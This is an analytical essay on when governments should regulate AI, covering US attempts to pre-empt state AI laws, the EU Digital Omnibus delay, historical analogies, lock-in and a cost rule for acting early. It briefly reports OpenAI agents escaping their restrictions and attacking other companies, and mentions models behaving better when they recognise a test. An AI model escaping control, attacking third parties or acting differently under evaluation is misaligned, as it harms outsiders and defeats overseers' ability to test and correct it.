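A year earlier, in July 2025, the Trump administration had published an AI Action Plan with dozens of recommendations for speeding up development, mainly to compete with other countries. The preamble, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*, calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the plan says AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It recommends withholding federal AI funding from states with burdensome AI rules, although Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) quotes a clause that leaves states free to pass "prudent laws".

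Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Action Plan Proposes Defunding States With Regulations* (2025) reported that the plan played down many of the potential threats. But the plan's priorities still included evaluations of AI systems, research into how they work, national security assessments and biosecurity, according to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*. The administration was betting that it could learn about the dangers first and regulate later if it had to.

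That bet would have been easier to defend if the administration had let the states regulate in the meantime, but it backed repeated attempts to stop them through federal pre-emption.

| Date | Attempt to override state AI laws | Federal rules offered in their place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year block in the budget bill | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | Similar block in the annual defence bill | None | Congress left it out |
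| December 2025 | Executive order | None yet; advisers to draft a proposal for Congress | In force, with limited legal power |
| June 2026 | House draft: three-year block on state laws about developing models | Large developers must address and disclose catastrophic risks | Not law by the end of November |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models | Not law by the end of November |

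Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) attributes the first defeat to media scrutiny and opposition from both parties. Before signing the executive order, Trump complained that companies could not be expected to seek "50 Approvals" and wrote, in capital letters, that AI would "be destroyed in its infancy". Route Fifty's *Trump plans to sign order preempting state AI laws* (2025) quotes him adding that there could be no doubt about it. He was forecasting a near, total and certain disaster, much as the people he calls doomers do, but for an industry.

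The order created a team in the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and directed the Commerce Department to list objectionable laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. It also directed advisers to leave certain subjects, such as child safety, out of the law they would propose, according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* argues that a president can do little of this without Congress. Its evidence is that his allies sought a bill to withhold the money, which they would not have needed if existing law already allowed it. Pressure can still work without legal authority. According to The Next Web (2026), the White House treated a Republican state bill as "existential" even though the bill covered only developers of the largest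 models and capped penalties at $1 million.

Congress rejected both blocks, so the states kept their laws. Several major ones took effect on 1 January 2026 (Schmidt, *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*). The country mainly lost time. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the Senate draft nearly fourteen months after the Action Plan came out. In between, OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions and attacked other companies, and Congress gave no agency the power to inspect such systems or stop their release.

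An earlier federal law might not have prevented those attacks. A power to block releases would not have stopped agents that caused damage before release, though a duty of care might have made OpenAI more cautious. The ten-year block on state action would have done far more harm. It would have lasted until 2035, and the forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expect AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027.

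It is also unclear what the country gained. Spending by the largest American cloud companies rose from about $150 billion in 2023 to a projected $770 billion in 2026, according to the United Nations panel. States were passing AI laws throughout that period, so the laws did not destroy the industry. But most were new or mild, and they offer little evidence of what stricter ones would do.

The later drafts would replace state rules with federal ones, which is a real change of approach, but they still divide people who want regulation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports one safety group's complaint that the House version does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think a federal standard may now pass, since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in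 November and take control in January.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Union has delayed some of its AI rules, though it never called the risks speculative. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024 and sets duties for "high-risk" systems, those used where mistakes can badly hurt people. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI used in hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure, according to The National Law Review. Makers of products with AI built in, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, a year longer than before.

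The preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives mostly practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards for complying with the law were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce it. Keeping to the old date would have raised companies' costs considerably. A briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) adds a political reason. The European Commission wanted to make Europe more competitive by cutting regulatory burdens, and Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned in an influential report that these burdens were heavier for European companies than for their rivals.

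The practical reasons are fairly convincing, because a company has trouble proving that its hiring software meets the law when nobody has written the standard. But rules can arrive late even when legislators start early, because passing a law is only part of preparing, and the Union did not finish the rest in two years.

The Commission had first proposed a flexible start, six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards were ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says that the Parliament and the Council of member governments rejected this in favour of fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the rules will not start sooner if the standards are finished early.

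The delay hurts job applicants and borrowers most. The postponed duties deal with bias, inaccuracy, unpredictable behaviour, poor security and lack of transparency. If biased software rejects a job applicant in 2027, the applicant can still sue under discrimination law, but the maker will not yet have had a specific duty to check for the bias. AI can also improve a lot during a sixteen-month delay. The United Nations panel reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in sixteen months.

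Some systems will escape the duties for longer. If a company lawfully starts selling a hiring program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model after the deadline without meeting the duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the later date allows more systems to qualify. This matters less when companies redesign their products often, as AI companies do.

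The amendment also made the law stricter in places. It bans AI systems that produce images of child abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent. But companies already had to ensure that their staff understood AI, and now they only have to support staff in learning about it. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* therefore slightly overstates the case when it says that nothing already in force was rolled back.

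Nobody yet knows how many people the original date would have protected. Companies working without standards might have complied badly or withdrawn useful products. The duties have little to do with extinction, so the delay is poor evidence that Europe ignored warnings of catastrophe.

### A warning ignored and a warning heeded

American financial regulators had a similar argument in 1998. Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, worried about privately traded bank derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower repays a loan. Her agency asked in a published paper whether this market needed more disclosure or larger reserves, but proposed no rules. The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission publicly objected the same day. Congress barred her agency for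 about six months from making new rules, and in 2000 it exempted most of these contracts from federal regulation and from state gambling laws that might have covered them.

In September 2008 the insurer AIG could not pay what it owed on derivatives that protected investors against mortgage losses, and the government rescued it with an initial $85 billion loan. Congress regulated the market in 2010, twelve years after Born's paper. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the 2000 law a key turning point toward the crisis, though four of its ten members dissented from its report. Born had asked for information about who owed what to whom, which regulators badly needed in 2008. She had not predicted a housing crash, though, and reckless mortgage lending would have done great damage anyway.

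The year 2000 computer problem arose because programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer might take "00" to mean 1900. A program calculating the age of a debt from 1998 would subtract 98 from 0 and get minus 98 years. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion or more finding and repairing such programs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the experts had exaggerated.

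Some Y2K faults that repairers missed show that the danger was real. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening results. Sceptics point out that Italy and Russia prepared much less and also had few problems, which is good evidence that richer countries wasted some of the money they spent on repairs. It does not show that they wasted all of it, because countries that started late relied less on computers and could use software that others had already repaired.

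Successful prevention looks like a false alarm because most people who take a risk come to no harm. Suppose that 100 towns each face a 10% chance that the computer running their waterworks will fail. Fifty towns pay for repairs, and none of them has a failure. About five of the other fifty do. A taxpayer in a town that paid sees that nothing went wrong, and if he looks at one town that didn't pay, there is a 90% chance that nothing went wrong there either. He will probably think the repairs were a waste. He would have to compare all the towns to see that the repairs prevented about five failures.

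No such comparison is possible for frontier AI, because a few companies develop it and everyone shares the consequences. The best evidence that a precaution was worth taking will often be a fault that testers find before it hurts anyone. In the 1990s, engineers could set a computer's clock forward to 2000 and watch what happened. AI testers have no check as simple, especially if a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

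### The optimists' case

The harm from too much caution is also hard to see, because nobody can name the patients whom an earlier treatment would have saved. AI is already producing medical benefits. According to the United Nations panel, more than 3 million researchers use protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold, and AI has helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, saving thousands from blindness. If a screening programme saves the sight of 3,000 people a year, a badly designed rule that delays it by sixteen months leaves 4,000 people blind who would have kept their sight.

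Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and one of the best-known teachers of AI, compares fears about AI to earlier fears about nuclear power. In his letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he argues that exaggerated fears about nuclear power, which he says oil companies encouraged, held back reactor construction. People burned other fuels instead, and the air pollution caused millions of early deaths. Ng offers no evidence about the oil companies, and high construction costs also discouraged building. But coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power per unit of electricity, so he is right that fear of one danger can expose people to a worse one. The comparison works less well for superintelligence, because even the worst reactor accident left most of the world unharmed, while people who fear superintelligence think an accident might kill everyone.

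Ng thinks fears about present harms are often overblown too. He says some companies overhired during the pandemic and now blame AI for layoffs, and that data centres are very efficient for the work they do. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but objects to campaigners who test messages on the public and spread the ones that turn people against AI. This is a reasonable complaint about motives, but it doesn't show that the harms are small, and Ng himself says AI warfare, lost jobs and children's welfare deserve serious attention.

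Regulation can also protect the largest companies from competition. If complying with a rule costs €200,000, a start-up with €2 million in revenue spends a tenth of its revenue on compliance, while a company with €20 billion spends a thousandth of one per cent. Ng accuses big AI companies of exaggerating the danger to stop others from giving away competing models. Lawmakers can reduce the problem with exemptions, and the Digital Omnibus extends several concessions for small firms to medium-sized ones. But removing rules can also favour large companies, and some industry groups told Route Fifty they feared Trump's order would do so.

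The best argument for pre-emption is that a company can't easily train a separate model for each state. Ng says one badly written state law could therefore hold back AI across the country, and perhaps the world. He supports a White House proposal that would override state limits on AI development but let states keep general consumer protection laws. His argument is a good reason to have one national rule, but the blocks on state laws that Congress rejected in 2025 would have left the country without one.

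How much people would lose through delay is uncertain. The United Nations panel could not say whether AI's gains on individual tasks will lead to faster economic growth. Regulation is also only one barrier to these benefits. The Indian screening programme worked because clinics already existed to treat the patients it found. Still, Todd found that most forecasters had underestimated AI, which suggests that patients may lose more from delay than people assumed, and that delay may leave regulators further behind.

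### When optimism is reasoned

Ng and a complacent official might oppose the same law, so their position on it does not show whether either has thought carefully about the risk. A better test is whether an optimist can say what evidence would change her mind. She might put it like this:

Companies should not need a licence to release a new model. I would change my mind if independent testers found that a model on sale could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, or if a company took more than a day to stop an escaped agent. The government should pay for those testers now.

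Evidence cannot change anyone's mind if nobody collects it. A complacent optimist says only that people have always feared new technology and that things usually turn out well, and could say the same after any incident that left most people alive.

By this test, Newsom did fairly well. He vetoed SB 1047 partly because he wanted rules based on evidence, and a year later he signed a narrower law. Andreessen does badly, because he regards any slowdown as a form of murder, which makes it hard for him to learn that one is necessary. Ng is in between. He wants to weigh benefits and harms scientifically and to restrict harmful uses of AI, but in his letter he names no finding that would lead him to accept limits on AI development.

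The Action Plan rightly supports evaluations, which could reveal a danger in time. But the phrase "at this early stage" implies that stronger rules might make sense later, without indicating how anyone would know when. The administration changed course in September 2026, when it agreed the accord with AI companies. Because it had not said beforehand what would persuade it, outsiders can't tell whether it was responding to evidence of danger or to public anger.

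The European Union said it delayed the duties because the standards and national authorities were not ready, a reason people can check. It will have been the real reason if both are ready by December 2027 and the duties take effect, but not if officials postpone the duties again when everything is ready.

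## Why early decisions can last for decades

If the European Union starts enforcing its postponed AI duties in December 2027, it will have lost sixteen months. The effects of a delay last longer than the delay itself when people spend the time building things they later can't afford to take down.

Many people who call for early action expect today's decisions about AI to have lasting effects. They think AI will soon become much more capable, and that companies and governments are now choosing how to build, sell and regulate it. As other people build on those choices, changing course will become harder every year. On this view, a person can influence AI more today than in ten years' time. That follows only if the choices are hard to undo, AI is about to change quickly, and people already know enough to choose well.

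### How a small lead grows

In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur studied technologies that become cheaper or more useful as more people adopt them, a property economists call increasing returns. A company with many customers spreads the cost of its factory over more sales and learns from experience, and its customers can share files, spare parts and advice. A technology that gets slightly ahead by luck may therefore win, even if its rival would have served people better in the long run.

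Arthur and the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski modelled this with an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball without looking, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the colours stand for two technologies, each draw is a new customer who copies an existing customer picked at random.

Red's expected final share of the urn always equals its current share, because every ball already in the urn is equally likely to multiply. At the start, that share is 50%. If the first ball drawn is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and red's expected final share rises by about 17 percentage points, to two thirds. If the urn holds 51 balls of each colour after 100 draws and the next ball is red, red's expected final share rises by only half a point, to 52 out of 103.

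The colour drawn first still ends up with the smaller share one time in four. But correcting an imbalance takes more and more balls as the draws continue. After a red first draw, adding one blue ball makes the colours equal again. If the urn holds 80 red and 22 blue balls after 100 draws, equalising them takes 58 more blue balls.

Red and blue usually coexist in this urn, but people often choose a leading technology at a higher rate than its share. If a customer's chance of choosing each colour were proportional to the square of its number of balls, she would choose red four times out of five when there were two red balls and one blue. In the long run, almost all the balls would be one colour.

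The model fits AI badly in one respect. Each draw adds one ball however full the urn is, so later draws matter less and less. Suppose each draw instead added as many balls as the urn already held. With 51 balls of each color, one red draw would then raise red's share from 50% to 75%. A technology whose use keeps doubling is more like this second urn. Each doubling adds as many customers as there were before, so a lead from three years ago may mean little.

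That may be why some deadlines have passed quietly. In *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began as the British government's "nudge unit", described how occasional use of AI becomes a habit, then a routine that colleagues plan around, and finally part of how an organisation works. It called the next 6–18 months a decisive period for shaping this process. Those months are now over or nearly over, and many people have since moved from asking chatbots questions to handing whole tasks to agents, so the habits they formed in 2025 do not seem to have constrained them much.

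The consultancy's first historical example was the QWERTY keyboard, which it said had survived although more efficient layouts exist. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this most famous case of lock-in in 1990. They found that the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout was weak, and that Dvorak himself may have been involved in the best-known test. People may have kept QWERTY partly because switching would have gained them little.

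### What lasts, and what people have changed

Technical standards resemble Arthur's urn most closely, since people adopt a standard mainly because others already use it. In 1981 engineers set a format for internet addresses that allows about 4.3 billion addresses, which turned out to be too few. They published a longer format in the 1990s, but much of the internet still relies on the old one because a network gains little by switching until others do.

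Yet people have reversed standards that looked permanent. In 1886 railway companies in the American South moved one rail by about three inches along more than 11,000 miles of track, most of it in two days, so that northern trains could use their lines. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right one morning in 1967. In both cases somebody could make everyone change at once. VHS videotape instead lost its dominance because the DVD was so much better that people stopped caring whether a film would play on their old machine.

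Many AI standards are still new enough to change easily. In November 2024 Anthropic published a protocol for connecting models to outside tools, such as calendars and databases. The first version did not specify how a tool should check that a request was authorised. A revision added this in March 2025, when far fewer programs depended on the protocol than do now.

Data centre owners typically replace AI chips after about five years, but a gas power station built to supply them can run for thirty or more. A chip with a dangerous flaw will eventually be replaced, while the site, its power lines and its demand for water remain. Governments can also inspect buildings on their own territory more easily than those abroad, so where companies build this decade may affect which countries have a say over AI in the 2040s.

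Laws gain defenders as people come to depend on them. The US Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, when fewer than one in five Americans used the internet and Google, Facebook and YouTube did not exist. The year before, a New York court had ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards, which gave companies a reason not to moderate. Congress responded by protecting websites, with some exceptions, from liability for what their users post, whether or not they moderate.

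Companies then built businesses that would have been too risky without this protection. In 2018 Congress removed it for sites that facilitate sex trafficking, but broader reforms failed, even though both Donald Trump and Joe Biden called for repeal in 2020. Large platforms lobby for the law, and so do small forums that could not afford the lawsuits. Republicans mostly complain that platforms remove too many posts and Democrats that they remove too few, so neither party's replacement has had a majority. Lock-in doesn't fully explain why the law has lasted, because many people think it protects free speech and would vote for it again.

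Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that it does not protect what an AI chatbot writes. If Congress gave AI companies similar legal protection now, they would design products and sign contracts that relied on it, and a later Congress would face resistance if it tried to remove that protection. Even a law that is hard to change can be repealed quickly when few businesses depend on it. The United States banned alcohol through a constitutional amendment, the hardest kind of law to change, but few businesses outside organised crime came to depend on the ban, and it was repealed within fourteen years.

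International institutions last partly because their founders can block changes. The United Nations Security Council still has the same five permanent members as in 1945, and each can veto any amendment to the UN Charter. India, the world's most populous country, is not among them. Governments are now founding institutions for AI. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) reports that China and 28 other countries created a World AI Cooperation Organization in July. That summer Sam Altman proposed a rival model, a US-led forum that would give countries access to the technology if they followed its standards.

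A country choosing between two organisations would have good reason to join the one its trading partners had joined, so an early lead in membership could grow. But an organisation can be founded early and still have very little influence. Governments created the League of Nations in 1920, ignored it in major crises, and dissolved it in 1946.

Power is harder to redistribute than a rail gauge is to change, because whoever holds power can block the change. A government that controlled the only superintelligence would care a great deal about losing it, whereas a railway company does not care how far apart its rails are.

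### The Collingridge dilemma

Acting early helps only if people can tell a good choice from a bad one. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

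The urn can illustrate the dilemma. If red balls were poisonous but nobody could tell until the hundredth draw, people would learn of the danger when it took 58 blue balls to restore the balance, although one would have been enough earlier.

Economists have difficulty measuring which jobs are most exposed to AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, cites Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who compared five measures of exposure. The measures differed most for telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, whose jobs many people worry about. A government that offered retraining to the most exposed workers would have to choose them using one measure, when the other four might give different results.

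An early rule can be wrong and still last. In 1865 the British Parliament, worried about heavy steam engines on public roads, limited them to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a person to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but kept the speed limits until 1896, by which time they also applied to much lighter petrol cars.

Companies that help write the first rules may write them to suit themselves. Görgen describes how the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published a plan for regulating AI within five weeks of one another in June and July 2026. He calls the resulting institutions "pre-designed by the regulated". The plans differ a good deal, and the one from Anthropic's Dario Amodei would constrain the companies through compulsory outside testing and the power to block a release. But a regulator that depended on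 the companies for its design, money and staff would be hard to make independent later.

Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that they could easily correct after discovering a mistake, rather than always wait. The European Union did this in one part of its AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but the European Commission can change that number without a new law.

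People can also learn about some dangers before the public depends on a product. AI companies test their models for weeks or months before releasing them, and inspectors who saw the results could ask for changes while they were still easy to make. This works for dangers that show up in a test, but no test in 1996 would have shown what social media would do to teenagers.

### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026 a group of economists called for urgent action while admitting how little they knew. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the four-sentence statement, *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). The economists wrote that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in far less time. They listed large job losses among the risks and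 major gains in living standards among the opportunities. They said economists, policymakers and technology leaders "must act now" to understand the economics of such AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it towards complementing people.

More than 200 people had signed by the first day, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Within days the total was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories included Paul Krugman on the left, Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* also lists industry signatories, including Jeff Dean of Google, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Sarah Friar of OpenAI. Demis Hassabis did not sign, although he had said in April that human-level AI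 would be like "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed".

Many people could agree with the statement partly because it commits none of them to anything. Görgen complains that it calls for guardrails and institutions without specifying who should pay for the guardrails or control the institutions.

The signatories also had different reasons for hurrying. Korinek, who is on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic, argues that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, still doubts that AI will advance as fast as its promoters claim, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking the economy*. In a post on X that Axios quoted, he wrote that steering AI must be "a first priority" because the industry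 is trying to replace workers when it should be helping them.

Korinek's argument holds even without lock-in, when a country can freely change every detail of its policy later. If the country needs five years to set up a good system of retraining and benefits, and AI displaces most of the affected workers within three, it must start at least two years before the job losses begin to be ready by the end of those three years. Acemoglu's argument relies more on increasing returns. Researchers train on the kind of AI that already exists, investors fund it and customers adapt to it, so a bad direction becomes harder to leave.

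John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thought the idea absurd. He objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. But Congress did eventually regulate steamboats, passing an effective inspection law in 1852, some 45 years after the first commercially successful one. By then, boiler explosions on American steamboats had killed more than 2,000 people. Korinek's point is that a country can correct a mistake that slowly only when the technology also spreads slowly.

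Cochrane's objection is stronger against guardrails and institutions than against research. The statement's first request is for people to understand the economics of AI, and a government would hardly regret paying for better statistics. The evidence is thin. The Decoder noted in July that no study had yet found a significant effect of AI on the labour market as a whole. But Brynjolfsson's own tracking of 4.6 million American workers shows employment falling by more than 4% a year among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, a decline that isn't visible in the overall figures.

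### The most important century

Holden Karnofsky, who has directed large grants for AI safety, argued in *The Most Important Century* (2021) that AI able to automate scientific research will probably arrive this century, and that humans as we know them will then stop being the main force in world events. He put the chance of such AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. He thought that whatever took over might settle the whole galaxy and stay much the same for billions of years.

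Karnofsky adds that people who expect slower progress should also find the present remarkable. If the settlement of the galaxy began 100,000 years later than he expects, the delay would be too small to see on a timeline of the galaxy's history. This is a good reason to think the era is special, but not the next few years in particular. Karnofsky acknowledges that someone who accepted the later date would have no reason to rush.

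The claim about billions of years depends on lock-in, and Karnofsky calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”*. He says past emperors failed to preserve their societies forever because they died, the next generation had other values, no government could watch everybody, and droughts or shortages upset their plans. Advanced technology might remove each of these obstacles. He is less sure that it would remove the threat of attack from rival states, which might continue to force societies to change. Even without lock-in, he thinks this century could be the last chance to influence how humans hand over to whatever comes next.

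The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more detailed account in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a dominant government that wants to keep its constitution forever. It trains an AI system to understand and enforce the constitution, and puts that system in charge of the army and police, which by then consist of machines. The government stores copies of the system in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the right goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle disputes about the American constitution.

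He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so he expects events before 2100 to settle a large part of how good or bad the very long run will be. He attributes most of the fall to things other than extinction or an AI takeover, such as a permanent concentration of power. The estimate is a personal judgement, and he is not confident that the events it depends on will happen.

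The government he imagines needs an AI system that reliably keeps the goals it was given. Nobody knows how to build one that is also far more intelligent than people, and Hubinger wrote in September that Anthropic had no plan for doing so yet. If researchers never learn how, no dictator can preserve his values in this way, though an AI system might still preserve its own.

The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill confuses two ways values might stop changing. An immortal ruler could take over the world and forbid change. Or, with nobody in charge, competition might gradually favour the values that spread best. The distinction matters for policy because the precautions conflict. A world authority strong enough to restrain competition would also tempt a would-be ruler to seize it.

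This is urgent only if change comes quickly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and his co-author argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing people to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another. They roughly estimate that fitting a century's progress into a decade would take a thousand times as much research effort, which they raise to ten thousand because experiments take time and equipment. Once AI matches human researchers, they expect its research capability to grow at least ten-billion-fold in ten years, far more than the ten-thousand-fold increase required.

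If a century of progress took only a decade, a law that took three years to pass would arrive after thirty years' worth of change at the earlier pace. But much of the forecast depends on how far additional thinking can replace building and testing, and laboratory results still have to reach hospitals and factories. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that institutions absorb inventions slowly, governments will have more time to change course than the forecast implies.

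A simpler reason to start early is that few people are doing the work. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, written for people choosing careers, estimates that only a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI. One more researcher probably makes a bigger difference in a field that small than in a crowded one, even if nothing is about to become permanent.

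### Every generation's turning point

In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, MacAskill (2020) had earlier doubted that this is the most influential time in history. He measured a time's influence by how much good a person could expect to do by spending, rather than investing, a given sum then. If a trillion trillion people are still to live, a randomly chosen one has a one in a million trillion chance of being among the million most influential, about the same as the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance is one in a hundred million.

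Raising even that second figure to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. For a barely significant result in a clinical trial, that ratio is about three. MacAskill thought informal arguments about future technology could not be millions of times stronger than such a trial, and that anyone who seems to themselves to be living at the hinge of history has probably made a mistake in their reasoning.

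Many people have overstated the urgency of their own time. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said some nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years unless countries restricted them. MacAskill quotes Li Si, who told the king of Qin in the third century BC that his chance to conquer the rival Chinese states was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si was partly right. Qin united China in 221 BC, and although the dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later, emperors ruled China for most of the next two thousand years.

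Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill's calculation assumes trillions of future people will exist, an assumption that people who warn of extinction doubt. Mogensen considers a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. If it is, a person's chance of being among the million most influential people left is one in 7,700. Multiplying by 10% gives one in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's first figure. Raising this to one in ten would still take strong evidence, so Mogensen weakens the argument from probability but does not prove that the present is the hinge of history.

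MacAskill's other argument was that people keep learning. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and had never heard of most of the dangers that worry people now. She would have done more good by leaving her money to a later generation, and perhaps people today should do the same. Money invested at 5% interest grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Mogensen objects that MacAskill does not clearly separate spending from investing. If the European had persuaded her neighbours that torture was wrong, and they had taught their children, it is unclear whether she would have been spending or investing.

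MacAskill thought the best argument against his own view was the speed of modern growth, which cannot continue for long by historical standards. If the economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. On this argument, humanity is making inventions unusually fast and is therefore more likely than usual to come across one that decides its future. He added that this might be equally true of the next few centuries. His later essay takes the possibility of lock-in this century more seriously, but the two positions are compatible, because a century can be very influential without being the most influential.

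This debate matters a great deal to a donor who can save her money for her grandchildren to spend, but much less to a minister, whose chance to inspect a model before its release ends when the model is released. The minister needs to know whether a particular rule will be harder to introduce in 2030 than it is now, and she can find that out without comparing the present with the next billion years.

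### Which decisions are hard to reverse

Some decisions about AI are much harder to reverse than others. The difficulty depends mainly on who has to agree to the change, how many other people rely on the decision, and whether there is still anything left to change.

| Decision | What reversing it would take | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A company offers a model through its own servers | Switch the model off | Low, though customers may object |
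| A regulator sets a threshold for testing | Issue a new rule | Low to moderate |
| A city approves a data centre with its own power station | Close it early and bear the cost | High for about thirty years |
| A legislature shields AI companies from lawsuits | Pass a new law against their opposition | High, and rising as companies rely on it |
| Governments found an institution and give members vetoes | Persuade every member with a veto, or leave | Very high |
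| A company publishes a model's weights | Find and delete every copy | Practically impossible |
| A government puts AI in charge of its army and police | Overrule whoever controls the AI | Possibly impossible |

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its maker. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. Meta could not have withdrawn the model even if it had turned out to be very dangerous. There are good reasons to publish weights, since doing so lets outside researchers study a model and small companies compete. But a company that is unsure whether to publish can wait a year and decide then, an option it loses once the weights are public.

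Testing rules are much easier to change, as long as the law lets a regulator adjust the details or expires unless legislators renew it. Mistakes in such rules can still do harm, as they did to owners of early British cars. Yet people sometimes use the lock-in argument against any early rule, even a reporting requirement, which is far less permanent than the Security Council.

Failing to make a rule can also be hard to reverse. If no law assigns liability when an AI agent damages a stranger's computer, companies will write contracts, buy insurance and set prices assuming they are not liable. A legislature that later wants to make them liable will have to take away an advantage they already have, which is usually harder than never granting it.

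## How to decide when to act and how strongly

Urgency depends on whether waiting closes off options, as well as on how bad the outcome would be. In roughly a billion years the Sun will make the Earth too hot for people to live on. That is about as bad as an outcome can be, but no government needs to deal with it this year, because it would lose nothing by starting next year. A dripping pipe is a far smaller danger, but it is more urgent, because a homeowner who waits until the ceiling falls in can no longer choose the cheap repair.

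### A rule for acting or waiting

Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that a new kind of AI agent is dangerous. If it is, it will do $100 billion of damage unless the government takes a $3 billion precaution, which would prevent all of it. She can pay for the precaution now or wait a year, when researchers will know for certain whether the agent is dangerous. But if it is, there is a 30% chance that the precaution will be too late by then.

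Acting now costs her $3 billion whether or not the danger is real. If she waits, there is a 90% chance that there is no danger and she spends nothing. In the other 10% of cases, she has a 30% chance of losing $100 billion and a 70% chance of paying $3 billion for a precaution that still works, which averages $32.1 billion. Waiting therefore costs $3.21 billion on average, slightly more than acting now.

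If the chance of being too late were only 5%, waiting would cost about $0.8 billion on average and she should wait, even though the danger would be just as likely and severe.

To put this generally, let p be the chance that the risk is real, L the loss, c the cost of the measure that prevents it, and q the chance that waiting makes it too late. Acting now costs c. Waiting costs p(qL + (1 − q)c) on average. Acting now is better when

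c < p(qL + (1 − q)c).

Collecting the terms with c on the left gives c(1 − p(1 − q)) < pqL, and therefore

c < pqL / (1 − p(1 − q)).

With p = 0.1 and L = 100, the most the minister should pay now is about 3.2 when q = 0.3 and about 0.55 when q = 0.05. At q = 0.05, the loss would have to be nearly six times as large to justify paying 3.2. When q is zero, she should pay nothing now, however large the loss, because she can always find out the truth and then act.

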